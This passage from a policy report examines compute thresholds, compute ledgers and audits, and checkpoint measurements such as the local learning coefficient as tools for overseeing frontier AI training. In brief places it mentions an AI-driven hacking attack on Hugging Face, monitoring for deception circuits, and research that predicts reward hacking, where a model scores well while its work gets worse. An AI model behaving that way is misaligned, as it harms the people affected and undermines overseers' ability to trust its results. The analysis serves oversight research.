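A developer's estimate must, in the developer's best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The European Commission allows this margin because precise counts can be difficult, especially before training ends. The developer must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

For the example run, an estimate of 1.05 × 10²⁵ means the true value could be anywhere from about 7.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵. Any estimate between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ leaves it unclear whether the model is above or below the threshold. The guidelines do not specify what a developer in this range should do. Notifying is safer, since it is a small burden.

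The margin could also hide a mistake. If the developer forgot to count RL and reported 9 × 10²⁴, the total would be too low by 1.5 × 10²⁴, or 17% of the reported figure, which is within the permitted error even though a whole stage of training is missing. The margin allows for imprecise measurement, not for omissions, but an official would notice this omission only in an itemised report like the table above.

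The developer also has to decide when it knows enough to notify. Erben and colleagues put this point at roughly one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins. They recommend an early notice once the company has allocated the compute, a fuller one when training is complete and another when the model is final. If the developer of the example run had planned the RL from the start, its first notice could be due before pretraining began. If it decided on the RL only after pretraining, the two weeks would start from that decision.

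### Whether compute finds the models that matter

The error margin affects only models close to the threshold, but a threshold in the wrong place could miss most of the models that a regulator cares about.

On 4 December 2026, the day Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures, fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Some had used considerably less, and some of the models below 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier. By these figures, most of a leading developer's new models were not "frontier models" under California's law.

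According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish concluded that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people had expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs stay the same size. McCandlish therefore argued that regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI accelerates research. Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their figures.

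McCandlish also said the Hugging Face attack fell outside the rules because they rely on the 10²⁶ threshold. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, also reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The threshold may be only part of the reason, since SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

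McCandlish did not name the models or give a figure for any of them. He later clarified that the total includes RL and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. He also noted that the number format is unknown. The format does not change the count of operations, but outsiders need to know it to work out how many chips the training took.

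It is also unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate private synthetic data or to train any larger model that it distilled into a smaller one. The Commission would count the compute for the synthetic data but not for the larger model. These choices could easily move a model across a threshold, and outsiders have to take the total on trust.

Even so, the disclosure is hard to reconcile with the idea that more compute reliably makes a model more dangerous. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok-3 is over the American threshold, but more capable models released in 2026 are not.

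Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already argued that the case for rules based on pretraining scale was weakening because companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a finished model uses more compute on each question. Caputo also thought that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which the falling loss figures of 2026 contradict. But a model's training total still leaves out the compute it uses to answer questions.

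There is a serious case for keeping compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and outsiders can check it against the hardware without seeing the code or data. Compute also tracks cost, so the filter mostly selects companies that can afford to comply. Erben and colleagues conclude that other measures do worse on these requirements, and McCandlish agrees that compute remains an important basis for AI research. The evidence connecting compute with ability is weaker. Among 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to have lower loss, but Erben and colleagues describe the link between compute and average test performance as weak. They do not consider compute a reliable guide to performance on any single task.

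That is good enough for a filter if crossing the threshold leads only to a notice and a closer look. A false alarm then creates some paperwork, while a model below the threshold may get no scrutiny. This is a reason to set a low threshold with light duties, then test the model's abilities before imposing heavier ones. The AI Act partly works this way, because the Commission can also place a model in the stricter class based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute.

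The main argument against a low threshold is the number of models it would catch. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues wanted to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. McCandlish's statement undermines that proposal, since the higher threshold would have excluded most of the year's Claude models. It also counts against their suggestion to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run. If one company trained an enormous model, that threshold would rise just as better algorithms were making smaller runs more capable.

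The investor David Sacks objects that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, with a 10²⁵ threshold, would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A separate test of company size, like the revenue test in the state laws, would solve much of this problem.

### A ledger for the whole company

If a capable model needs less compute, the run that produces it takes up a smaller share of the company's chips and is easier to overlook. A regulator who wants to know about every large run therefore has to look at all of the company's computing.

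Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a ledger for this purpose. They designed it to verify a slowdown in which companies move compute from improving their models to other uses. It would work as follows:

1. The company logs every workload, meaning every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Research entries also identify the code and datasets, and link to any other jobs that the work started. When a model answers requests, the entry gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the answers later feed into training.
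2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the workloads by whether they improve the company's models. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
3. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and adds them up. It also estimates how long chips sat idle, for example as spares or during breakdowns.
4. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects chosen at random from those it classified as not improving capabilities.
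5. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In the example, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes 19%. Another 2% serves customers but produces text that the company later trains on. Classifiers that detect misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. Under a slowdown, capabilities research might fall to 20% and serving customers might rise to 51%.

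An auditor could also use the ledger to check the report on a single run. At 40% utilisation, the example run's pretraining takes 6.25 million chip-hours. If the ledger's entries for the run add up to 9 million, either the compute report or the ledger needs correcting.

Checking the classification against a random sample of projects takes little effort. The company draws projects with probability proportional to their compute. If a mislabelled project used 10% of the compute in the sampled group, 30 independent draws would include it with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. For a project that used 2%, the probability is about 45% in one disclosure and 97% over six, provided the project keeps running. The check then works only if someone recognises from the project's description that the label is wrong.

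Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures where a false statement carries a penalty. They would begin with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect the prospect of liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers much more carefully. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already presents three public measures, including the company's compute allocation, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify them. California's SB 27 would require such reports monthly.

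The ledger has weaknesses, and Dean and Larsen consider its basic version too weak to verify a slowdown. Its entries come from the company's own logging system, and it does not cover computing that the company uses elsewhere without declaring it. Separating capabilities work from other research takes judgement, and a company under pressure will tend to judge in its own favour. Some customers' contracts prevent the company from keeping their conversations, so an auditor can't read them. Executives could lie, or employees could mislead them. Dean and Larsen believe that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat.

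### Purchases, bills and power

An auditor can test the ledger's total against records that other companies also hold. Suppose the developer of the example run has 100,000 chips, some of them rented, and the auditor examines a 91-day quarter.

| Record | Figure for the quarter | Use to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and leases | 100,000 chips × 2,184 hours = 218 million chip-hours | sets the total that the ledger has to explain |
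| Cloud bills | chip-hours rented, by provider and date | shows whether the ledger includes all rented chips |
| Electricity meters | up to about 306 gigawatt-hours, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip with servers and cooling | shows whether chips recorded as idle were drawing much power |

The ledger's entries, including idle time, should add up to 218 million chip-hours. If they add up to 190 million, the company has to account for the other 28 million. The totals will never match exactly, because some chips arrive or break down during the quarter, so the auditor and the company should agree beforehand on how large a gap needs an explanation.

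Published accounts are too coarse to show whether any training compute was left out, so an auditor needs the contracts and invoices. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm. If all of that had paid for chips, it would have bought 3.3 billion chip-hours at $3 an hour, or 4.9 billion at $2. These prices are illustrative, but the difference between the two totals is enough for more than 200 runs like the example. Prices also vary within a company. Anthropic attributed a fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

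The auditor also has to decide which chips count as the company's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes attributing that capacity to the developer as debatable. Similarly, outsiders can't easily separate Google DeepMind's frontier research from the rest of its parent company's business. A ledger should list the data centres and cloud accounts it covers, so readers can see what falls outside it.

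Cloud providers could supply independent evidence. Erben and colleagues note that providers hold data about their customers' workloads that an official might use to estimate the size of a training run. The provider would not have to reveal the customer's code. But the authority to demand this information under the AI Act is unclear, and providers may resist because they have promised their customers confidentiality.

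Electricity use shows how busy the chips were but little about what they were doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect workloads to be difficult to classify from power consumption when a determined government is trying to mislead the inspectors. RL makes classification harder still, because generating attempts for a model to learn from involves much the same operations as answering customers.

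### Why an unreported run is harder to rule out

When a developer reports a training run, an auditor can ask for the logs, compare the two compute counts and perhaps repeat a segment of training. A claim that no other large run took place is harder to check because it covers every chip the company could have used, at every hour, including chips the auditor has never heard of. A single hidden run would disprove the claim, but even a large set of honest records can't quite prove it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof.

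Auditors can deal with part of the problem by subtraction, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The company registers what its chips did, and the auditor verifies as many entries as possible. The company then has to show that the chip-hours left over are too few for a forbidden or unreported run.

For the developer with 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, or 32% of the quarter's total. The auditor could rule out such a run by verifying a little over 68% of the chip-hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes only 6.9 million chip-hours, so the auditor would have to verify about 97%. The lower threshold that McCandlish recommends would cover more of the important models, but the auditor could leave only a tenth as many chip-hours unverified.

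At that level, small uncertainties matter. The 7% of idle time in Dean and Larsen's example is more than twice the permitted remainder, so the auditor would have to confirm that those chips were idle. An error of 6% would hardly affect a claim that capabilities work had fallen from 66% to 20% of the company's compute. But if the error is 6% of all chip-hours, it amounts to 13 million chip-hours in the quarter, nearly enough for two runs like the example, including their RL.

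The subtraction also depends on whether the auditor knows what the verified chips did. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, or fitting chips with secure processors that can save snapshots of their memory. Most of these tools still need years of development. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Both studies assume that a government may be cheating with a state's resources. A regulator overseeing a domestic company has an easier task, since it may be able to demand invoices, question staff and punish false answers.

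Subtraction can't reveal chips that are missing from the total. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer can spread one run over several sites. This tracking would have to extend well beyond the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so even perfect ledgers from all five would leave most of it uncovered.

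Other evidence can point to an undeclared run. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, although a more efficient algorithm would produce the same result, and McCandlish's statement implies that such algorithms are now common. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. A large run needs many engineers, and any of them could reveal it even if the regulator had not found the chips.

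After doing all this, an auditor should state how large a run could still have gone undetected, on which chips and over what period. If the auditor had verified 90% of the example developer's chip-hours for the quarter, 21.8 million would remain unverified, enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation and more if the chips ran more efficiently. The auditor could then rule out an unreported run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the declared chips, but not one the size of the example run.

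## Which structural measurements could go into a report

An accurate compute total shows how large a training run was, but finding out what the model learned and when requires measuring its checkpoints. The available measurements range from numbers that developers already log to the local learning coefficient (LLC), which needs a separate sampling run for every checkpoint. Those that need less computation are mostly easier to interpret, but each detects only what somebody thought to look for. The LLC could in principle detect a change that nobody expected, though the best evidence for it comes from very small models.

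### Gradient norms and the slope of the loss

The gradient norm belongs in a report as a record of training stability, but it is poor evidence about the model's structure. The training software already computes it, and a sudden rise usually means that training has become unstable. The norm is one number for all the weights together, so a small mechanism can form without visibly affecting it, and a change in the data can move it even when the structure stays the same. In *K2-Horizon*, it gave little warning even of loss spikes.

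The slope of the loss curve is just as easy to compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, ranks it as the crudest way to detect a transition. A transition that affects overall performance appears as a bump in the curve, but most are too small to show up, so a smooth curve is not evidence that none occurred. The survey also describes how researchers get more information from logged measurements by fitting a hidden Markov model to several of them at once. The method treats the run as passing through a few unobserved states and estimates when it moved from one to the next, which gives researchers specific points to study more closely.

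### Loss on fixed subsets of text

A developer can set aside several collections of text before the run, never train on them, and compute the loss on each at every checkpoint. Because the text stays the same, these losses remain comparable when the training data change, unlike the training losses in *K2-Horizon*. A regulator might want separate collections for computer code, virology and long documents. A sudden fall in the loss on one collection means the model has learned something useful for that kind of text.

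The difference between two losses can isolate a single ability. The in-context learning score, introduced by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022, is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. General skill at prediction affects both losses, so the difference mainly reflects how much the additional preceding text helps the model. Barez and colleagues describe the score changing abruptly during a short period in which the overall loss shows only a small bump.

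*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies the same idea to grammar. It compares a model's perplexity on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences at successive checkpoints, then uses change-point detection to find when the model's ability to tell them apart shifts. The method can't date a change more precisely than the gap between two checkpoints, and the researchers saved checkpoints less often as training went on.

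A fixed subset can't reveal an ability that its texts don't exercise. A partial remedy is to track the loss on each training example and group the examples whose losses fall together. Researchers have used this method to find concepts that a model learned abruptly without any visible event in the overall loss curve. But somebody has to read the examples in each group and work out what they have in common.

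### Capability tests on checkpoints

A capability test measures what a checkpoint can do, for example by calculating the share of programming problems it solves. A jump in the score may mean that the model has gained an ability, but the scoring method can also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

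This effect explains some reported jumps, but according to Barez and colleagues it does not explain all of them, because some transitions also appear in continuous measures. A report should therefore give a continuous score, such as the average log-probability of the correct answer, next to the accuracy.

Tests can also miss an ability that a checkpoint already has. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested Pythia-1B, an open billion-parameter model, on strings of nested brackets. The model supplied the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time, but 77% of its errors were opening brackets that would also have been legal. When only the four kinds of closing bracket were compared, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time. A model in pretraining has only learned to continue text, so its test scores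 can understate what it could do after a little fine-tuning. A developer could fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint before testing it, though this would take some extra compute.

### Representations and known circuits

Some measurements of the network's internals take little compute. One is effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the network's internal vectors vary. During pretraining it drops sharply, recovers, and later falls again, according to *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026). *Logic Before Language* (2026) cites research that used such measures to divide pretraining into three phases. A turn in the curve is easy to detect, but it does not show which ability changed.

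Researchers can take more specific measurements when they already understand a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a computation. The best-known circuit continues repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, it finds the earlier A B and predicts C. It depends on induction heads, a kind of attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) checked whether induction heads had formed by using 10,000 random sequences that each contained a repeated token, and measuring how strongly each head attended from the second occurrence back to the first.

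Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, in the same period as the jump in the in-context learning score. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, the jump came earlier and appeared even in one-layer models, which otherwise never acquire the ability. This is good evidence that induction heads produce the ability, which the timing alone would not establish.

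This kind of measurement uses little compute, but somebody has to understand the circuit first, so a developer can't watch for a deception circuit that nobody has described. Researchers usually work out a circuit in a finished model and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. The examples here concern repetition and brackets, and others in the survey concern grammar, factual recall and arithmetic.

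### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) can be used without knowing in advance what to look for. Some changes to a trained network's weights raise the loss, while others barely affect it. The loss surface is degenerate where many changes barely affect the loss, and the LLC measures this degeneracy.

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how degenerate the loss surface is near a checkpoint. As ε gets smaller, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the checkpoint's shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so a more degenerate surface has a lower λ. In simple cases, each direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds ½ to λ, each direction in which it rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and each direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. For two weights, a loss of w₁² + w₂² gives λ = 1,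 and a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ gives λ = ¾. Steepness doesn't affect λ, so 100w₁² adds the same ½ as w₁².

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it:

λ̂ = n × β × (average of L(w) − L(w\*))

- w\* stands for the checkpoint's weights, and L(w\*) for their loss.
- w stands for weights sampled near the checkpoint, and the average is over all the samples.
- n is the number of data points used to compute the loss.
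- β is the inverse temperature. The product nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours weights with low loss.

The usual sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It starts from w\* and repeats a step much like a training step. Each step computes the gradient on a batch of text, moves the weights slightly downhill, pulls them back towards w\* and adds random noise. In theory, the method visits each w with a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²), where γ sets the strength of the pull. Researchers run several independent chains of steps and average the losses. On a degenerate surface, the weights can move around without raising the loss much, which gives a low estimate.

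Suppose nβ is 30, a checkpoint of the example run has a loss of 1.8, and the sampled weights have an average loss of 5.8. The estimate is 30 × (5.8 − 1.8) = 120. This number means very little unless it is compared with estimates from other checkpoints of the same run under the same settings. A rise suggests that the model's solution has become more complex, and a fall suggests that it has become simpler.

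Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to be visible in the LLC, so it can miss smaller ones. Measuring it separately for parts of a model might help. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated it for individual attention heads in a two-layer model and could follow the heads as they took on different roles.

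### Stages in small transformers

The main experiment used a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues estimated its LLC at checkpoints throughout training, using 20 chains of 200 steps each. They divided training into five stages, with boundaries where the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure. *Embryology* later used the same five stages.

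| Steps | LLC curve | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | first stage | which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | second stage | to use the positions of tokens, and common sequences of three or four |
| 6,500–8,500 | third stage, with a falling LLC | the first part of the induction circuit |
| 8,500–17,000 | fourth stage | the induction heads that complete the circuit |
| after 17,000 | fifth stage | no clear main change |

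The heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. A structural measurement could therefore give some warning of a new ability, at least in a model this small.

The researchers repeated the training with other random seeds. All five runs showed the first four stages, but in three of them the fifth stage split into two. The estimates were also noisy late in training, so the method was least reliable when a large model would be most capable.

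They also trained a model with about 50,000 parameters to solve regression problems from examples, and again found five stages. In the third and fourth, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A safety evaluator would want to know about this decline, but an ordinary test loss would not show it. Standard measures of the loss surface's curvature missed three of the four boundaries between stages.

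To find the boundaries, the team smoothed the LLC curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and marked the points where the slope was close to zero. The result depends on the interval between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of the logarithm and the definition of "close to zero". A developer should fix these choices before the run, along with the sampling settings, because software can then find the boundaries without further human judgement.

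### Larger models

By late 2026, researchers had estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) for language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) measured it in Pythia models of many sizes between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. The LLC rose smoothly in all but the three smallest models, which had 14 to 70 million parameters. If stage boundaries are defined as the points where the LLC curve levels off, the larger models had none between those steps.

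The measurements may have started too late to include the clearest boundary, when induction heads form. Pythia models train on about 2 million tokens per step. If their induction heads form over the same range of training tokens as in Olsson's models, this happens between about steps 1,200 and 2,400, and the first measured checkpoint falls near the end of that range. A late start would explain why no early boundary was found, but not why no later ones were.

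Urdshals and colleagues also checked their LLC estimates against how far each model could be compressed. They rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until its loss had risen by 0.5. The number of values left at that point was closely related to the model's LLC, and a linear fit explained at least 98% of the variation over selected ranges of checkpoints. This is encouraging, but both quantities rise during training, so they would correlate to some extent anyway.

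The absolute values are implausible. Models with millions to billions of parameters all had estimates in the hundreds, and the estimates changed with the temperature setting. With nβ at 30, as in this study, an estimate of 120 means that the sampled weights had an average loss 4 higher than the checkpoint's, or about 55 times the perplexity. The estimate therefore reflects models that predict text far worse than the checkpoint does.

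The bracket study by Ji and colleagues confirms the problem in Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the researchers strengthened the pull enough to prevent this, the estimate no longer reflected the data. They therefore sampled changes to one component at a time and kept only the changes that left the predictions nearly the same. They did this for 144 components at all 154 published checkpoints.

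They then compared the results with a circuit of 26 components that they had identified separately by removing or altering parts of the network. When the loss surface around a component became steeper or flatter between neighbouring checkpoints, the component's importance to the bracket task tended to change too (median correlation 0.51), but much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, hardly tracked the growing importance of components in the circuit (0.09), though it tracked the other components better (0.47). Such a count might show when a mechanism forms but not when it becomes stronger.

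The standard sampler's estimate changed as the model learned to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket (0.46), while the more careful measurements did not track this learning. The standard estimate seems to measure something real, but probably not the local geometry in its definition.

The largest related measurement involved a reward model with 9 billion parameters. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used the same kind of sampling to estimate how each of about 74,500 training examples affected the model's biases, which took around 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. They used the results to adjust the training of a 27-billion-parameter model, but did not sample that model. The study shows that the sampling can be useful at 9 billion parameters, though it did not look for stages.

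These measurements come from models far smaller than those at the frontier. The example run's model is 14 times as large as the largest Pythia model measured, and the *K2-Horizon* flagship is 54 times as large. Pythia-6.9B took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to train. The example run's pretraining used more than 700 times as much compute, and a run at the American threshold would use about 8,000 times as much.

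Frontier developers have contributed some of the research. Anthropic published the work on induction heads in 2022, before it had released a product. The later LLC studies used small research models and the open Pythia models. Barez and colleagues reviewed research, not the system cards and risk reports that companies publish about their models, so their survey does not establish whether any company has published a stage measurement for a frontier run. Companies may also take such measurements and keep them private, so a regulator would do best to ask them.

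### What the measurements would cost

Each step of LLC sampling costs about as much per token as a step of training. Suppose the developer of the example run takes 2,000 sampling steps per checkpoint, with 1.5 × 10⁶ tokens in each. One estimate then costs

6 × 10¹¹ × 2,000 × 1.5 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Estimates at 100 checkpoints take a total of 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of pretraining compute. But the structural trigger suggested for the Code of Practice requires an estimate at every tenth checkpoint. That makes 1,000 estimates, which would take 20% of pretraining compute, and few developers would accept that. Using a tenth as many tokens per step would bring the total back down to 2% but make each estimate noisier.

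| Measurement | Assumed work per checkpoint | FLOP per checkpoint | 1,000 checkpoints, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | none, already logged | 0 | 0 |
| Induction-head score | read 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.003% |
| Loss on fixed subsets | read 10⁷ tokens | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Capability tests | read or generate 10⁷ tokens | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
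| LLC, lighter sampling | 2,000 steps of 1.5 × 10⁵ tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 2% |
| LLC, heavier sampling | 2,000 steps of 1.5 × 10⁶ tokens | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 20% |

The lighter setting uses 3 × 10⁸ tokens per estimate, close to the 4 × 10⁸ in the two-layer experiment and more than ten times the number that Urdshals and colleagues used for their largest models. Hoogland and colleagues expect the number of samples needed to be independent of model size, but nobody has tested this on a model as large as the example.

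Actual chip time could be several times higher than estimated from these FLOP counts. One estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on an Nvidia H200, but the same arithmetic should have taken about 45 minutes at 40% utilisation. If the example developer's software were equally slow, the 2% would become more than 9% of the chip-hours used for pretraining. Good engineers could probably close most of that gap.

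### Whether the argument for reporting holds

The argument for putting structural measurements in reports has four premises:

1. Training has real stages.
2. Developers can detect them in large models.
3. The stages have some bearing on risk.
4. The recipient of a report can act on them.

There is good evidence that training has real stages. The two-layer model went through the same early stages with every seed, and experiments on induction heads changed the timing of a transition by changing its cause. *Logic Before Language* also reports that language models acquire skills in a broadly consistent order across seeds, model families and training data. Still, models learn much of what they know gradually. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tracked how language models come to represent numbers and found smooth improvement from the start. Even a sharp transition can be the sum of many attention heads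 that each change slowly. A report can still use stages, because it only needs some important changes to be concentrated in time, and some are. However, a model may gain new abilities during a run that shows no stage boundaries.

The weakest premise in the case for reporting the LLC is that it can detect transitions in large models. The smooth curves in the larger Pythia models count directly against this premise, as does the evidence that the standard sampler strays too far. Barez and colleagues add that nearly all the evidence is retrospective. Researchers matched boundaries to events they already knew about, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition. A supporter could reply that researchers have looked at few large models, with crude settings, and that estimates for individual components may reveal transitions that don't show up in the total. That would justify trials on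 large models, but not making the measurement compulsory now. The premise is much better supported for losses on fixed subsets and for capability tests, which need only the checkpoints and ordinary software for running the model.

There is also a gap after pretraining. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts LLC estimation to reinforcement learning, so developers could try it at that stage. They would need to validate it separately for language models, whose tasks and rewards change during later training.

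The connection with risk is indirect. In the language models, the known stages concern word pairs, common phrases and repeated text, none of which worries a regulator. A dangerous ability could also develop gradually, without producing a boundary. However, internal changes sometimes precede the behaviour they support. In one study covered by the survey, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was at a plateau, before its performance improved quickly. The closest evidence on risk comes from later stages of training. One group used measurements such as the diversity of a model's outputs to predict reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well while the quality of its work falls. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, their method would rank the first as riskier 82% of the time. This supports monitoring training dynamics, but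 the work involved neither the LLC nor stage boundaries.

Measuring the LLC is worthwhile only if a boundary leads to a broad investigation, in which people compare the outputs and internal structure of the checkpoints on either side without deciding beforehand what to look for. If a recipient would only ask for the usual capability tests of those two checkpoints, the developer might as well run the tests throughout training and skip the LLC, because testing 1,000 checkpoints would take about a hundredth as much compute as the lighter LLC sampling. Developers would have to set aside staff for the broader investigation, and should report whether they did.

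On this evidence, a report should include losses on fixed subsets of data, capability tests on checkpoints, and measurements of known circuits where relevant. Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) are worth including as a trial, mainly to gather the evidence from large models that is now missing. Nobody should treat a smooth LLC curve as evidence that a model is safe.

### A minimum entry

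The report entry for an LLC measurement needs enough detail for another person to repeat the measurement and check whether the developer followed its own rule. The entry below covers the stage boundary at step 350,000 of the example run.

| Field | What the developer states | Example run (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | the formula and the version of the code | nβ × (average sampled loss − checkpoint loss) |
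| Settings | temperature, pull, step size, chains, steps, tokens per step and seeds | nβ = 30; γ = 300; step size 10⁻⁶; 10 chains of 200 steps; 1.5 × 10⁵ tokens per step; same seeds every time |
| Data | which text, and whether the model trained on it | 3 × 10⁸ tokens of held-out text, the same at every checkpoint |
| Checkpoints | how many the developer planned, measured and lost | every 1,000 steps; 1,000 planned, 996 usable, 4 failed |
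| Uncertainty | the spread between repeats with new seeds | standard deviation of 2, from 5 repeats at each of 20 checkpoints |
| Detection rule | the exact rule and the date of its adoption | 5 estimates in a row more than 6 above, or 6 below, a line fitted to the previous 50; adopted before step 0 |
| Result | the estimates themselves | expected 150 at steps 351,000 to 355,000; found 141, 140, 138, 138 and 137 |
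| Action taken | what the developer did, when, and what it found | tested the checkpoints at steps 350,000 and 355,000; two staff compared them for three days; no new dangerous ability; training continued |

The detection rule uses only past estimates because the developer has to apply it while the run continues. Looking for a plateau in a smoothed curve works better after the run, when there are estimates before and after each point. A report could include both results, as long as it presents them separately.

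Repeats with new seeds are necessary because many teams use the same seeds at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother but hides part of the uncertainty. The developer can also check the sampler on the benchmark in *From Global to Local* (2025), which provides networks whose true LLC is known from theory. If the sampler fails, that is a reason to distrust its estimates for a large language model, though they could still be wrong if it passes.

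The count of failed estimates is important. An estimate can fail because sampling diverges numerically, stops before it has settled, or moves to weights with lower loss, which makes the estimate negative. Urdshals and colleagues excluded the latest Pythia checkpoints, and one small model's checkpoint with a very large estimate, because the original training appeared to have become unstable. That was reasonable in a study of compression. But in a report to a regulator, an extreme estimate during unstable training could be the most interesting result, so the developer should list and explain it.

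A developer should also file an entry when the rule detects nothing. If reports covered only the boundaries developers found, nobody could tell how often the measurement stayed flat while a capability test showed a large change.

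## The pretraining-loss figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Measuring pretraining loss takes far less compute than estimating the LLC. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's figures on 22 November 2026, and Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's on 4 December. The debate that followed is a practical test of how much outsiders can learn from one training statistic.

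Both companies plotted one loss value per model against time, so the example run, with its million logged values, would be a single point.

### OpenAI's figures and the case for common limits

OpenAI took 13 models as they stood after pretraining and computed each one's loss on the same held-out text from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token, which was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

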